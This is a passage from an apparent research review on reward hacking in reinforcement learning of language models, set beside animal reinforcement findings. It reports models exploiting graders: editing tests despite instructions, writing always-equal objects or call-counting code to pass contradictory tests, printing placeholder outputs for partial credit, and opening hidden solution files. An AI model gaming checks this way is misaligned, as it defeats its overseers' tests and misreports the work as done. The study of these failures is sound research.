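The results from Clay and colleagues suggest that reward both creates exploits and amplifies existing ones, and that the schedule matters most at intermediate exploit frequencies. If reward can teach any behavior that earns it, copies of a model that start with different exploit rates should end with similar rates under the same schedule. If reward mainly amplifies what a model already does, copies that start with more exploits should end with more under every schedule.

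The experiment would need long runs and many repeats. If a model starts out exploiting the checker in 0.01 per cent of attempts and its behaviour doesn't change, a run of 12,800 attempts has about a 28 per cent chance of containing no exploit. The researchers should also question the copies about the checker during training, as Beigi and colleagues did, because one copy with no visible exploits may be much closer to its first exploit than another.

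## Whether dense reward or an easier task reduces exploits

Partial credit can add a flaw to a reward, but it can also make honest work more rewarding relative to an existing exploit. To separate these effects, researchers have to keep the model, the loophole and the exploit's reward the same and change only how they score honest work. Tests of task difficulty need similar care, because making the task harder may also make the exploit harder.

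Few experiments meet this standard. Most studies that compare partial credit with all-or-nothing scoring measure only how well the model does the task after training, which doesn't show how much of any shortfall came from exploits.

### One hidden bonus under five scoring rules

Prime Intellect ran the closest comparison, using its hidden bonus for an arbitrary word, in this case "silver". It kept the prompts and the bonus the same and changed how the checks on each text (nine in one prompt) counted towards the visible score.

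| What earned the visible score | Visible score during training | Steps until the bonus was half saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Passing every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Passing the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Partial credit slowed the spread of "silver" when all the checks counted and only the way of combining them changed. About half of the model's texts contained the word by step 38 when it had to pass every check to earn any reward, but not until step 58 when it earned a share of the score for each check it passed.

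In three runs that differed only in how many checks counted, the exploit spread fastest on the easiest version and slowest on the intermediate one. It took 47 steps with one easy check, 77 with seven checks and 58 with all of them.

Prime Intellect concludes that exploits spread when the model can't improve its honest reward, either because that reward is out of reach or because it is already at its maximum. In both cases, the model can gain only the bonus from the exploit. When the model can still improve its honest reward, learning to do so limits the spread of exploits.

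Both runs that had a full visible score reached the halfway point before either of the runs in which the score could improve. The view that scarce reward drives learners towards exploits does not predict this, because it implies that a model with a full score should be the slowest to exploit. The view does fit the run in which the visible score stayed near zero.

These are single runs, so chance could explain some of the differences. In a separate set of runs with "silver", the one with an unaltered prompt took off at step 64. If that run also averaged all the checks, two runs of the same setup took off six steps apart, almost as much as the seven steps between "any one check" and the average of all checks.

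The two slowest runs also fit the explanation badly. The visible score rose by 0.28 in the run with all the checks and by only 0.18 in the run with seven. If room for improvement delays an exploit, the exploit should have come later in the run with all the checks, but it came 19 steps sooner. That unexplained gap is nearly as large as the 20-step delay that partial credit seemed to produce.

The experiment also can't show that any way of scoring prevents the exploit. A text can pass every check and still contain "silver", so the text with the highest total reward always contains the word. The scoring could change only how soon the model learned to use it, and all five runs passed the halfway point within 100 steps.

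### Why a flat honest reward could speed up an exploit

Prime Intellect describes the mechanism as competition between the visible score and the bonus for a limited training signal. Each attempt provides little more information than whether it beat the group's average.

The advantage calculation in GRPO shows how this could work. Suppose the bonus has a weight of 0.2 in the total reward, and one text in a group of 16 contains "silver". If all 16 texts have the same visible score, the standard deviation of their rewards is

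0.2 × √(1/16 × 15/16) ≈ 0.048

and the advantage of the text with "silver" is

(0.2 × 15/16) / 0.048 ≈ 3.87

This advantage is the same as for a single success under all-or-nothing scoring. The weight of 0.2 cancels out of the numerator and denominator, so a bonus with a weight of 0.002 would produce the same advantage. The result is also the same whether the visible scores are all 0 or all 1. A tiny flaw can therefore dominate an update when nothing else distinguishes the attempts.

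Now suppose that the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and that the text with "silver" has an average one. The visible part adds 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 to the spread of rewards, and the advantage falls to

0.1875 / √(0.12² + 0.048²) ≈ 1.45

Differences in honest work have cut the push towards "silver" by more than half.

The reduction comes entirely from dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, the text with "silver" has an advantage of 0.19 in both cases, and differences in the visible score only add noise. Many training programs also rescale each update by the size of recent ones, which could have a similar effect. But the basic learning rule doesn't fix the total size of an update, so the size of the effect should depend on the training software as well as the reward.

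Prime Intellect also found that the bonus varied most within groups almost exactly when the exploit began to spread rapidly. This only weakly supports the explanation, because a yes-or-no bonus always varies most when about half the attempts earn it.

The "already full" half of the explanation probably applies only to flaws that add reward on top of a full visible score. The hidden word "silver" earned such a bonus, and a judge that favours long answers might similarly reward padding in an answer that is already correct. Rewriting a checker, however, earns the same reward as an honest pass. If every honest attempt already passes, all attempts score 1 and every advantage is zero, so training doesn't reinforce the exploit. Making a task very easy should therefore protect against rewriting the checker, even though it didn't protect against the hidden word.

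In one variation, Prime Intellect added a check that no word contained the letter "v", which the exploit was bound to fail because it relies on the word "silver". The exploit spread more readily than before. Prime Intellect attributes this to a lower ceiling on the visible score, since so many English words contain a "v". A simpler reason may also be that a text containing "have" or "every" has already failed the new check, so adding "silver" brings no further penalty.

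Some evidence from a more realistic exploit fits the idea that a stall in honest reward contributes to cheating. In the arithmetic game with a rewritable checker, Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating began when the honest score levelled off in two models and when it dropped in two others. The levelling off could have helped cause the cheating. The drops are harder to interpret because the cheating may have caused them, since rewriting the checker reduces the incentive to solve the puzzle.

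### Partial credit in ordinary training

Other teams compared partial credit with all-or-nothing scoring without planting an exploit. Their results show how easily partial credit can become one.

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, trained Qwen3-4B to solve competition problems in the programming language Lua. In the standard version, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and nothing otherwise. In two further runs, a program that gave a wrong answer but finished without an error earned 0.2. The models learned to collect the 0.2, often announcing a "draft" answer and then writing a program that ignored the problem and printed something like "0".

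The payoffs explain why. A program that prints "0" is almost certain to earn 0.2. Suppose that half of the model's failed honest programs finish without an error. If a share p of its honest attempts succeed, they earn on average

p + (1 − p) × 0.5 × 0.2

which exceeds 0.2 only when p is above about 11 per cent. Below that, the model earns more by giving up. On a separate set of Lua problems, the original model solved 11 per cent, so it may well have started near the point where giving up paid better.

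On held-out problems, the two models trained with partial credit solved 13.3 and 15.6 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent for the model trained without it. The gap was smaller on a separate set of Lua problems, where they solved 18.6 and 20.2 per cent, compared with 23.0. Chance could account for much of the Lua gap, because two other runs with all-or-nothing scoring and the same main settings solved only 19.9 and 21.6 per cent of those problems. The empty programs are stronger evidence than these scores. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit for passing the example tests shown in the prompt, and the models tended to write the answers to those tests directly into their programs.

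This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reward density, because the 0.2 reward was what the model could exploit. It shows the danger of rewarding something a model can do without attempting the task. The share of tests a program passes might be a better measure of progress, because it is harder to raise with an empty program.

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested that measure on three models, using GRPO and a similar rule that omits the division by the standard deviation. They kept all other settings the same and trained each model for 768 steps. Partial credit made little difference to the share of problems solved on one try, which ranged from 0.3 points higher to 2.2 points lower than with all-or-nothing scoring. When the models had 16 tries at each problem, the share solved was about two points lower with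 partial credit in all four comparisons.

Partial credit made the reward denser, since almost half of the scores in the groups that gave a training signal fell between 0 and 1. But those scores were a poor guide to progress. Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which none of the model's attempts passed every test. They used another language model to separate the failed programs that needed only small repairs from those that took a wrong approach, ran too slowly or were fitted to the tests. Both kinds appeared on 318 problems, and on 36.5 per cent of these, the highest-scoring program of the second kind passed more tests than the highest-scoring near-correct one.

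In one example, the task was to multiply all the numbers in a grid except one and give the remainder after dividing by 12,345. A program that computed the enormous full product passed 84 per cent of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program took the right approach but failed every test because of one mistake. Partial credit therefore reinforced an approach that was too slow to pass every test and discouraged one that would have worked with a single fix.

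The 36.5 per cent is how often partial credit favoured the wrong attempt on problems where all-or-nothing scoring would have taught the model nothing. It is not an exploit rate, because a slow program can be an honest attempt. Partial credit would also favour programs fitted to the tests, but the study didn't measure how often such programs became more common.

### When researchers suspect an exploit

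A drop in performance under dense reward can look like an exploit without being one. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-SQL*, trained a model to turn questions into database queries. The model first selects the columns of the database that it needs and then writes the query. With sparse reward, a selection earned credit only if it exactly matched the set of columns that successful queries had used most often. With dense reward, it earned

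share of a successful set that it covered − 0.5 × share of its columns that no successful query had used

The model answered 63.6 per cent of test questions correctly before reward training, 65.3 per cent after training with sparse reward and 62.1 per cent after training with dense reward. Chen and colleagues suggest that the dense reward may have led to reward hacking, in which the model made selections that looked reasonable but were incomplete.

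The formula also has the opposite flaw of not always penalizing unnecessary columns. Suppose one successful query used the columns for name and age, and another used those for city and date. Selecting all four earns the full score of 1, because it includes every column from a successful query and none that all successful queries avoided. Selecting only the two columns needed earns the same score, so the model has no reason to leave out the extra ones. Chen and colleagues did not count how often either kind of selection occurred.

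Their other explanation has more direct support. The same model performs both steps, and during much of training the dense reward for selecting columns produced updates about twice as large as the reward for writing queries did. The selections themselves improved slightly. When a separate model wrote queries from them, its accuracy rose from 61.5 to 62.3 per cent, although sparse reward raised it further, to 64.2. The whole system got worse even though the selections improved, so the damage was probably in the query writing, and an exploit in the selection step can't be the main cause.

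### A direct test with unreliable detectors

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) varied reward density and counted exploits. They gave agents rewards that were dense or sparse, closely or loosely matched to the true goal, and simple or complex. They ran each of the eight combinations 15 times in each of five environments, for a total of 600 runs. They report 18.7 per cent less reward hacking with dense reward than with sparse reward, and 31.2 per cent less when the reward closely matched the goal.

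This experiment appears to be the best evidence that dense reward reduces exploits, but it is hard to trust because the study doesn't define "dense" or "sparse" here or describe the five environments. Readers can't tell whether the dense reward was potential-based, gave credit for real progress, or just arrived more often.

Automated detectors counted the exploits, and 23 per cent of their alarms in this experiment were false. False alarms may have been more common under sparse reward, which would make dense reward look safer than it is. One detector looks for sudden jumps in reward, and another looks for a weak correlation between the reward and the true goal over 50 time steps. A sparse reward stays at zero for long periods and then jumps, even when the agent is doing what its designer wants, so such an agent could set off either detector more easily than it would under dense reward.

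Matching the reward to the goal had a larger effect, which fits the view that flaws in the reward matter more than its schedule. But this result depends on the same detectors, so it calls for the same caution.

More precise feedback about which actions earned the reward doesn't seem to help much either. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds where the visible reward differed from a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Training raised the visible reward but didn't improve the hidden measure, and sometimes worsened it. Assigning credit more finely to individual moves didn't solve the problem. The result fits the earlier argument that well-timed feedback, such as a trainer's click, reduces spurious behaviour but not exploits, though the study didn't test dense reward itself.

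These studies don't establish that reward density alone makes exploits more or less common. If a model can earn credit without attempting the task, it has a new exploit. Credit for real progress may delay an existing exploit, but the clearest evidence for that is one pair of runs with a small model.

Researchers could settle the question by training copies of a model under three scoring rules, with a checker that the model can rewrite. One rule would reward only passing the checker. Another would add credit for progress, measured by a reliable second test that the model can't reach. The last would give every failed attempt a fixed credit equal to the average credit for progress. If credit works by raising the reward for honest work, the fixed credit should delay the exploit too. If it works by giving the model something to improve, only the credit for progress should delay it. The learning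 rule would have to omit the division by the standard deviation, because that division would cancel the fixed credit completely. The runs would also have to be long enough to show whether credit prevents the exploit or only delays it.

### Harder tasks with an equally easy exploit

The evidence is more consistent for task difficulty than for dense reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that dense reward had no clear effect on exploits but that easier problems made them rarer.

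Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, came close to changing difficulty alone, though they only tested models that were already trained. They gave five leading models Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding 15-puzzle. Each game came with a mock file system that contained a hidden solution and code with a bug the model could exploit. The researchers made the puzzles harder in five steps by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. For most models and games, exploits became more common at each step.

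The solution file was as easy to open at the hardest level as at the easiest, so the exploit kept its value while honest success became less likely. Another possible explanation is that harder puzzles take longer and so give a model more time to come across the file. That could be true of the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but it is less likely for Wordle, which the researchers made harder by cutting the number of guesses.

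Each combination of model, game and level had only ten games, so a single exploit changes a rate by ten percentage points. The overall trend is more reliable than any single rate, and it agrees with Thaman's finding that every model used exploits more often on harder versions of the tasks.

### Tasks with no honest solution

The extreme case is a task that an agent can pass only through an exploit. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks by changing the tests in two existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. Some versions changed the expected answer in one test, and others added a test that conflicted with an existing one. The researchers told the agents to follow the written description, not to alter the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flaw.

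On tasks based on repairs to real software, GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54 per cent of the time when tests conflicted. On short competition problems with one wrong expected answer, it cheated 2.9 per cent of the time. The near-zero rate that Gabor and colleagues used as a comparison is close to the rate on the competition problems, but would badly understate cheating on the software repairs.

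Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly exploited the tests by editing them, despite the instruction not to. GPT-5 sometimes wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests could both pass. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote a program that counted how many times a test had called it and gave a different answer on the second call.

Honest success was impossible in all the tasks, yet one model's cheating rate ranged from 2.9 to 76 per cent, so low honest success doesn't lead to a fixed amount of cheating. The two sets of tasks differed in the tools the agents had and the programs they had to change.

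Zhong and colleagues also found that, among the software repairs, agents cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy, which seems to contradict the puzzle results. They suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated program before it can cheat on it. When Khalifa and colleagues tested their cheating models on two sets of programming problems, exploits were also less common on the harder set. They attribute this to the exploits being harder to carry out.

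The payoff condition can reconcile these findings. Difficulty lowers the chance that honest work succeeds, but it can also lower the chance that an exploit succeeds. In the puzzles, the exploit was opening a file, which stayed easy, so difficulty lowered only the chance of solving the puzzle honestly. In the impossible tasks, honest work could never succeed, so extra difficulty could affect only the exploit. A harder task should therefore increase exploits when it lowers the chance of honest success more than the chance of a successful exploit.

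### Repeated failure

Harder tasks might also encourage cheating by making agents fail more often within a single attempt. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit several solutions and told them which tests had failed. On the software repairs with conflicting tests, this raised the average cheating rate across models from 33 to 38 per cent. It also raised honest success on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent. Failure may have pushed the agents towards cheating, but extra submissions also gave them more chances to make a cheat work, so either or both could explain the rise in cheating.

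Letting the agents end the task by flagging it for a human had a much larger effect. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Most of the cheating by the two OpenAI models evidently depended on the lack of an accepted way to stop, not just on the task being impossible.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines a model's internal activity as failures accumulate. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity for each emotion. They then gave the model programming tasks whose requirements it could not meet. In one, it had to sum a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Its first program was correct but too slow. It then identified a mathematical property shared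 by all the test lists and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property.

The pattern linked to "desperate" was weak during the first attempt. It grew stronger after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and faded once the shortcut passed the tests. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern across a set of similar tasks, the model used exploits more often. Strengthening the pattern for "calm" made exploits rarer.

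The intervention shows that these patterns can influence cheating, which a correlation alone could not. It doesn't show how much of the cheating after repeated failure comes from the "desperate" pattern, because the artificial boost may be much stronger than the natural rise. To measure this, researchers could let the model fail as usual while holding the pattern at its starting level. If cheating still became more common with each failure, something else would have to be causing most of the increase.

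The result does not mean that the model feels desperate, and Anthropic does not claim that it does. According to the company, the model learned these patterns mainly from the human writing it was first trained on, in which people under pressure often cut corners. If so, this is another case of an existing habit, with failure triggering a response that the model had before any reward schedule applied.

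Threats in a prompt seem to increase exploits less than actual failure does. Roth and colleagues told models that they would be punished for losing, or that their existence depended on winning. Exploit rates barely changed, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated slightly less under the greater threat. A threat at the start of a task may not activate the pattern that repeated failure does. But the studies used different models and tasks, so they don't test this directly.

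On current evidence, making a task easier usually reduces exploits as long as the exploit stays equally available. The main exception is the hidden bonus, which spread quickly when the visible task was trivial. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model stronger or weaker hints on the same problems, so that its honest success rate ranged from almost 0% to almost 100% while the exploit stayed equally easy. They would train the model once with an exploit that earns the same reward as an honest success, and once with an exploit that earns a bonus on top. If Prime Intellect is right, the exploit with the bonus should spread most slowly at moderate difficulty. The exploit that only matches an honest success should become steadily less common as the hints get stronger.

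## Whether irregular or occasional reward makes unwanted behaviour form and last

A schedule can make reward uncertain by delivering it at unpredictable times or by rewarding a behaviour only some of the times it occurs. In animals, unpredictable timing mostly affects when they perform a behaviour. Occasional reward matters more after reward stops, because animals often persist longer with a behaviour that was rewarded only sometimes than with one that was rewarded every time. If machines learned in the same way, an exploit that worked occasionally would be harder to remove than one that always worked.

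### Free food at fixed and variable times

Irregular free food can sustain a pigeon's useless pecking, but it doesn't do so reliably. In several experiments, including a 1968 study by Michael Zeiler that tested both fixed and variable times, pigeons first pecked for food on a fixed-interval or variable-interval schedule and then received free food at similar intervals. Many meals would still arrive soon after a peck, so coincidence could have kept the birds pecking. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, a review, reports that pecking declined in many of these experiments, often to near zero. Neuringer's birds, however, did keep pecking when free food came at irregular times.

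Food given at regular intervals has a clearer effect on timing. In *Temporal control on periodic schedules*, Staddon and Frank studied pigeons on fixed-interval schedules, which required a peck for food, and on fixed-time schedules, which did not. On both, when a bird began pecking later in an interval, it pecked faster or sped up more quickly. The birds seem to have tracked the time until the next meal even when pecking had no effect on the food.

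Useless behaviour can form without a predictable interval, though. Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons came to peck the feeder wall on both the regular and irregular schedules. Ferster and Skinner's advice to make free food irregular may still help against movements that a bird fits into one part of the interval, but it would not have prevented the pecking.

### Agents that move to keep time

Some movements that look useless help an agent keep time. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) gave simulated agents a task from animal research. The agent looked at a cross on a screen and saw two flashes, between a sixth of a second and 1.7 seconds apart. It then had to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target, and earned a reward if its wait was close enough.

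One version of the agent had a memory network, which carries information from one moment to the next. This version learned the task almost perfectly. Between the flashes it kept its gaze near the cross while the network's activity rose steadily. After the second flash the activity fell, reaching its starting level when the time was up.

The other version had no memory and could react only to what was currently on the screen. It still learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash, its gaze followed a fixed path. At the second flash, it switched to another path that reached the target after roughly the right delay, so the position of its gaze indicated how much time had passed. Deverett and colleagues compare this with rats that timed an interval by performing a stereotyped sequence of movements.

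The agent needed these gaze paths to earn its reward, though an observer could easily mistake them for superstition. They also strengthen the explanation that the walk to the far corner in the Invest game served as a timer, because the agent with another way to keep time made no such detour.

Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Chronocooked*, built a closer match to a fixed-interval schedule. An agent in a small kitchen puts an onion in an oven, which starts a hidden timer. Trying to take the soup out early has no effect, but the agent can collect it at any time after the set interval. Its only reward is 1 for delivering the soup. Agents with enough memory learned the benchmark's timing tasks, and on this one the elapsed time influenced when they acted. An agent without memory had limited success. Because the kitchen has only a few squares, an agent may be less able to keep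 time by its position there than by moving its gaze across a whole screen.

The oven also allows useless behaviour that doesn't depend on coincidence. An agent that tries the oven at every step gets its soup as early as one that waits for exactly the right moment. Its early tries don't affect its reward, so it has no incentive to drop them.

Neither experiment compared regular with irregular reward. The flashes always showed the agent how long to wait, and the oven's set time was the same on every attempt. Randomly varying the oven's time between attempts would allow that comparison. Movements that serve as a timer should then become rarer, since the agent could no longer use them to tell when the soup was ready, and repeated checking should become more common.

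### Why occasional reward can outlast constant reward

Suppose one rat gets food after every tone and another gets it after one tone in three, and then the food stops for both. The second rat will usually keep checking the food tray for longer. Psychologists call this the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*, and Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, trace it to work by Lloyd Humphreys in 1939. It occurs in many species and under a wide range of conditions, according to *Avian Emotions*. The effect is hard to explain with many theories of learning because, as Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell point out in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, these theories link responding to the strength of an association, and fewer rewards should make an association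 weaker.

In Abram Amsel's explanation, an animal that expects food and gets none becomes frustrated. On a partial schedule this happens repeatedly during training, and food eventually follows if the animal carries on, so it learns to respond while frustrated. An animal that has always been given food becomes frustrated for the first time during extinction, and it hasn't learned to keep responding in that state.

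E. J. Capaldi explained the effect by memory instead of emotion. The animal remembers how the last few trials ended, and if food often follows a run of failures, the memory of failure becomes a cue to try again. During extinction the animal remembers only failures, which is familiar if it was trained on a partial schedule but strange if it has never failed before.

C. R. Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed that animals estimate how often food should come and give up when too many expected rewards have gone missing. *Affective–associative two-process theory* summarises their account in terms of the number of expected rewards omitted. Suppose a rat stops after missing five expected rewards. It would stop after five trials if every trial used to be rewarded, after 15 if one in three was, and after 25 if one in five was.

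### Missing rewards or unrewarded trials

Partial schedules usually also give less food per minute, which makes these explanations hard to separate. Chan and Harris (2019), in *The partial reinforcement extinction effect*, equalised the rate. Rats learned about a ten-second signal that led to food on a third of its trials and a 30-second signal that always did. Both gave one reward per 30 seconds of signal. The rats took about three times as many trials to start responding less to the partial signal as to the other, and about five times as many when the partial signal had led to food on one trial in five. If rats tracked only the rate over time, responding to the two signals should have faded together.

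These ratios match a count of missing rewards, provided that rats count in trials rather than seconds. Experiments in Chan's thesis, *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, also suggest that rats count in trials. Giving partially rewarded rats more extinction trials eliminated the effect, but giving them longer trials did not.

The matching ratios still don't show whether a rat learns the chance of food per trial or something specific from the trials without food. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, tried to separate these possibilities. They first compared a signal that always brought one food pellet with one that always brought two. Doubling the rate of reward made no reliable difference to extinction, whereas rewarding a signal on only half its trials slowed extinction as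 usual.

Their more revealing experiments used a signal A, which appeared sometimes alone and sometimes together with a second signal, X. When A alone always brought food and the pair did so only sometimes, rats persisted longer with the pair. When the pair always brought food and A alone did so only sometimes, the rats gave up on both at about the same rate. They should have given up on the pair sooner if persistence depended only on how often the pair itself had been rewarded. What they had learned when A went unrewarded apparently carried over to the pair, although the pair had always brought food. This is good evidence for explanations like Capaldi's and Amsel's, in which unrewarded trials teach the animal something.

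In *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, Gallistel (2025) objects to such explanations in general, arguing that a missing reward can affect an animal only if the reward was due at a particular time, which is never the case when food comes at random moments. The objection is weaker for these rat experiments, because each signal marked a trial. It is also weak for a language model in training, because a grader scores every attempt, so a failure always has a definite place.

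Two studies in mice found that partial reinforcement did not slow extinction. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, matched the rate of reward as Chan and Harris had done, and found in two experiments that the chance of reward per trial had no effect on extinction. It did affect how much the mice searched for food just after a signal ended, so they had learned about the odds. *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* reports that mice shocked on half of their trials lost their fear as quickly as mice shocked on every trial, though the experiment used only six or twelve training trials. Both teams used closely related laboratory mice, so the lack of an effect may be due to the animals as much as the procedures. Either way, we shouldn't assume that slower extinction after partial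 reinforcement is a law of learning when making predictions about machines.

Hochman and Erev had people choose repeatedly between options. Partial reward for one option made people somewhat more likely to keep choosing it after the reward stopped, but it reduced their choice of that option by much more during training. Over the whole experiment, partial reward increased choice of the option when the alternative was relatively unattractive and decreased it when the alternative was attractive.

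The model that best fitted these choices assumes that people recall occasions when the previous four outcomes matched the latest four, and choose whichever option gave the best reward then. After four failures in a row, someone from a partial schedule may remember earlier runs of four failures that ended in a reward, while someone who had always been rewarded has no such memory. The alternative to an exploit is doing the task as intended. If that is fairly well rewarded, an exploit that works only occasionally may not form easily, however long it would last once learned.

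### A simple learner predicts the opposite

Many reinforcement learning programs keep an estimate of what an action is worth and adjust it after every outcome:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded trial removes a tenth of the current value. If a reward of 1 always followed the action, its value starts extinction at 1.0. If the reward followed half the time, the value starts near 0.5. Suppose the learner stops when the value falls below 0.1. After *n* trials without reward, the two values are

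1.0 × 0.9ⁿ and 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ

The first drops below 0.1 on trial 22 (0.098) and the second on trial 16 (0.093). The learner with the less reliable reward gives up sooner because it has less to unlearn.

| Chance of reward before it stopped | Trials until the value learner stops | Trials until five expected rewards are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 5 |
| 50% | 16 | 10 |
| One in three | 12 | 15 |
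| 20% | 7 | 25 |

The value learner also fails to match findings on reward size. A larger reward gives it a higher value to work down from, so it should keep responding for longer after rewards stop, for 29 trials if the reward was 2. But *Resistance to Extinction*, a university course chapter, cites experiments in which larger rewards led to faster extinction, and Harris and colleagues found no reliable difference between one pellet and two.

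Language models usually learn by adjusting a policy directly, and the basic rule for doing this does not produce a partial reinforcement extinction effect either. Suppose honest work earns 0.2 on average and a model starts by using an exploit in half of its attempts. An exploit that always earns 1 beats honest work by 0.8, while one that earns 1 half the time beats it by 0.3 on average. After 1,000 average updates, the model uses the exploit in about 99 per cent of attempts if it is reliable, or about 98 per cent if it is not.

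Once the developer closes the loophole, the exploit earns nothing and honest work earns 0.2 more. At any given exploit rate, each update now moves the model away from the reliable exploit a quarter as far as an update used to move it towards that exploit (0.2/0.8), so the exploit takes 4,000 updates to fall back to half of all attempts. For the unreliable exploit, the fraction is two-thirds (0.2/0.3) and the fall takes 1,500 updates. With equal training, the exploit that always earned a reward therefore lasts longer, which is the opposite of the pattern seen in rats.

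If the developer instead trained both models until they used the exploit equally often, the exploits would fade equally fast. The policy consists of its current probabilities, which don't show whether steady or occasional reward produced them.

A bigger difference from animals is that some models may not stop at all when the reward stops. A pigeon stops pecking when food stops, even if nothing else in the cage offers food, but a model trained with group comparisons such as GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Suppose a model exploits the grader in 99 per cent of its attempts and succeeds in 20 per cent of the rest. After the grader is repaired, only about 3 per cent of groups of 16 will contain a success, and the model will learn nothing from the others. An exploit could therefore be very persistent on hard tasks under any schedule, because few attempts succeed without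 it.

### Memory, or a guess about the rule

To behave like the rats, a learner would need to connect its present failures with its earlier ones. Memory of recent outcomes would be enough if the learner could use it as a cue. On a partial schedule, it would learn that trying again after a failure is often rewarded, as in Capaldi's theory, and it would encounter the same cue during extinction.

A learner can also infer whether the rule has changed. Suppose it stops when its current run of failures would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of occurring under the old rule. If the action used to be rewarded half the time, seven failures are enough, since 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. If it was rewarded one time in five, the learner needs 21, since 0.8²¹ is about 0.009. If it was always rewarded, one failure is enough. Real animals persist longer than this after constant reward, presumably because they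 allow for occasional failures, but they still stop sooner when reward used to be more frequent.

*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a reinforcement learning agent that Redish and colleagues built. The agent used the time since its last reward to judge which situation it was in, and it showed the partial reinforcement extinction effect because occasional reward had made training and extinction look alike. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* explains the effect in a similar way, as a change in the learner's beliefs about which of several hidden conditions applies.

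In ordinary training, a language model doesn't have this kind of memory from one attempt to the next, because it can't see its earlier attempts or their scores. Within one long attempt, however, an agent can read everything that has happened so far, including which tricks worked. If it has seen a trick fail three times and then succeed, it has the information that Capaldi's rats had. The animal effect is therefore more likely to appear within a long attempt than from one training update to the next.

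### Graders that pay unreliably

Researchers have run many experiments with graders that make random errors. In some, the grader randomly withholds reward, which is the error closest to partial reinforcement. But they measured how well models learn, not how long models persist in a behaviour.

In the analysis of such graders in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the important quantity is

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

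A grader's J is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a grader accepts half of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, J is 0.5 and the model should learn at roughly half the normal speed. If J is zero, reward carries no information about correctness. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more and training makes the model worse. Experiments on writing code agreed with this overall, but at the same J, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones.

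Some models still learn well when many rewards are wrong at random. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent, although the resulting J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

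Random grading errors give a model no pattern to exploit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares them with errors that a model can learn to trigger. The researchers trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, and altered an accurate grader to introduce each kind of error. Random errors mostly delayed learning. In other runs, the grader accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code, made up the output and ended with almost no correct answers.

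Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a pattern appears before training and whether answers containing it tend to be right. A common pattern that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse, while a rare one usually disappears because accurate rewards for other answers make it less likely before it can spread.

They also ran the closest existing test of an exploit that is rewarded only part of the time. They replaced the faulty grader with an accurate one at every tenth or every second step, hoping to rescue the training. The model had no indication of which grader would score it. When the accurate grader scored every second step, the exploit earned a reward for a wrong answer only half the time.

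Using the accurate grader at every tenth step largely restored progress where the exploit had only stopped it. Where the exploit had caused a collapse, this schedule only slowed the collapse, and the model needed the accurate grader at every second step to avoid it. In most cases, though, the models kept using the exploit, learning to include the trigger and also do the arithmetic correctly.

Halving the exploit's opportunities didn't remove it because a model could use the trigger and still answer correctly without losing reward under either grader. The trigger guaranteed a reward when the faulty grader was in use, and it made no difference under the accurate grader as long as the answer was right. Partial reward thus made the exploit a habit alongside the work instead of a replacement for it, at least where the two were compatible. An exploit that rules out honest work, such as printing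 "0" in place of a program, might not last under partial reward.

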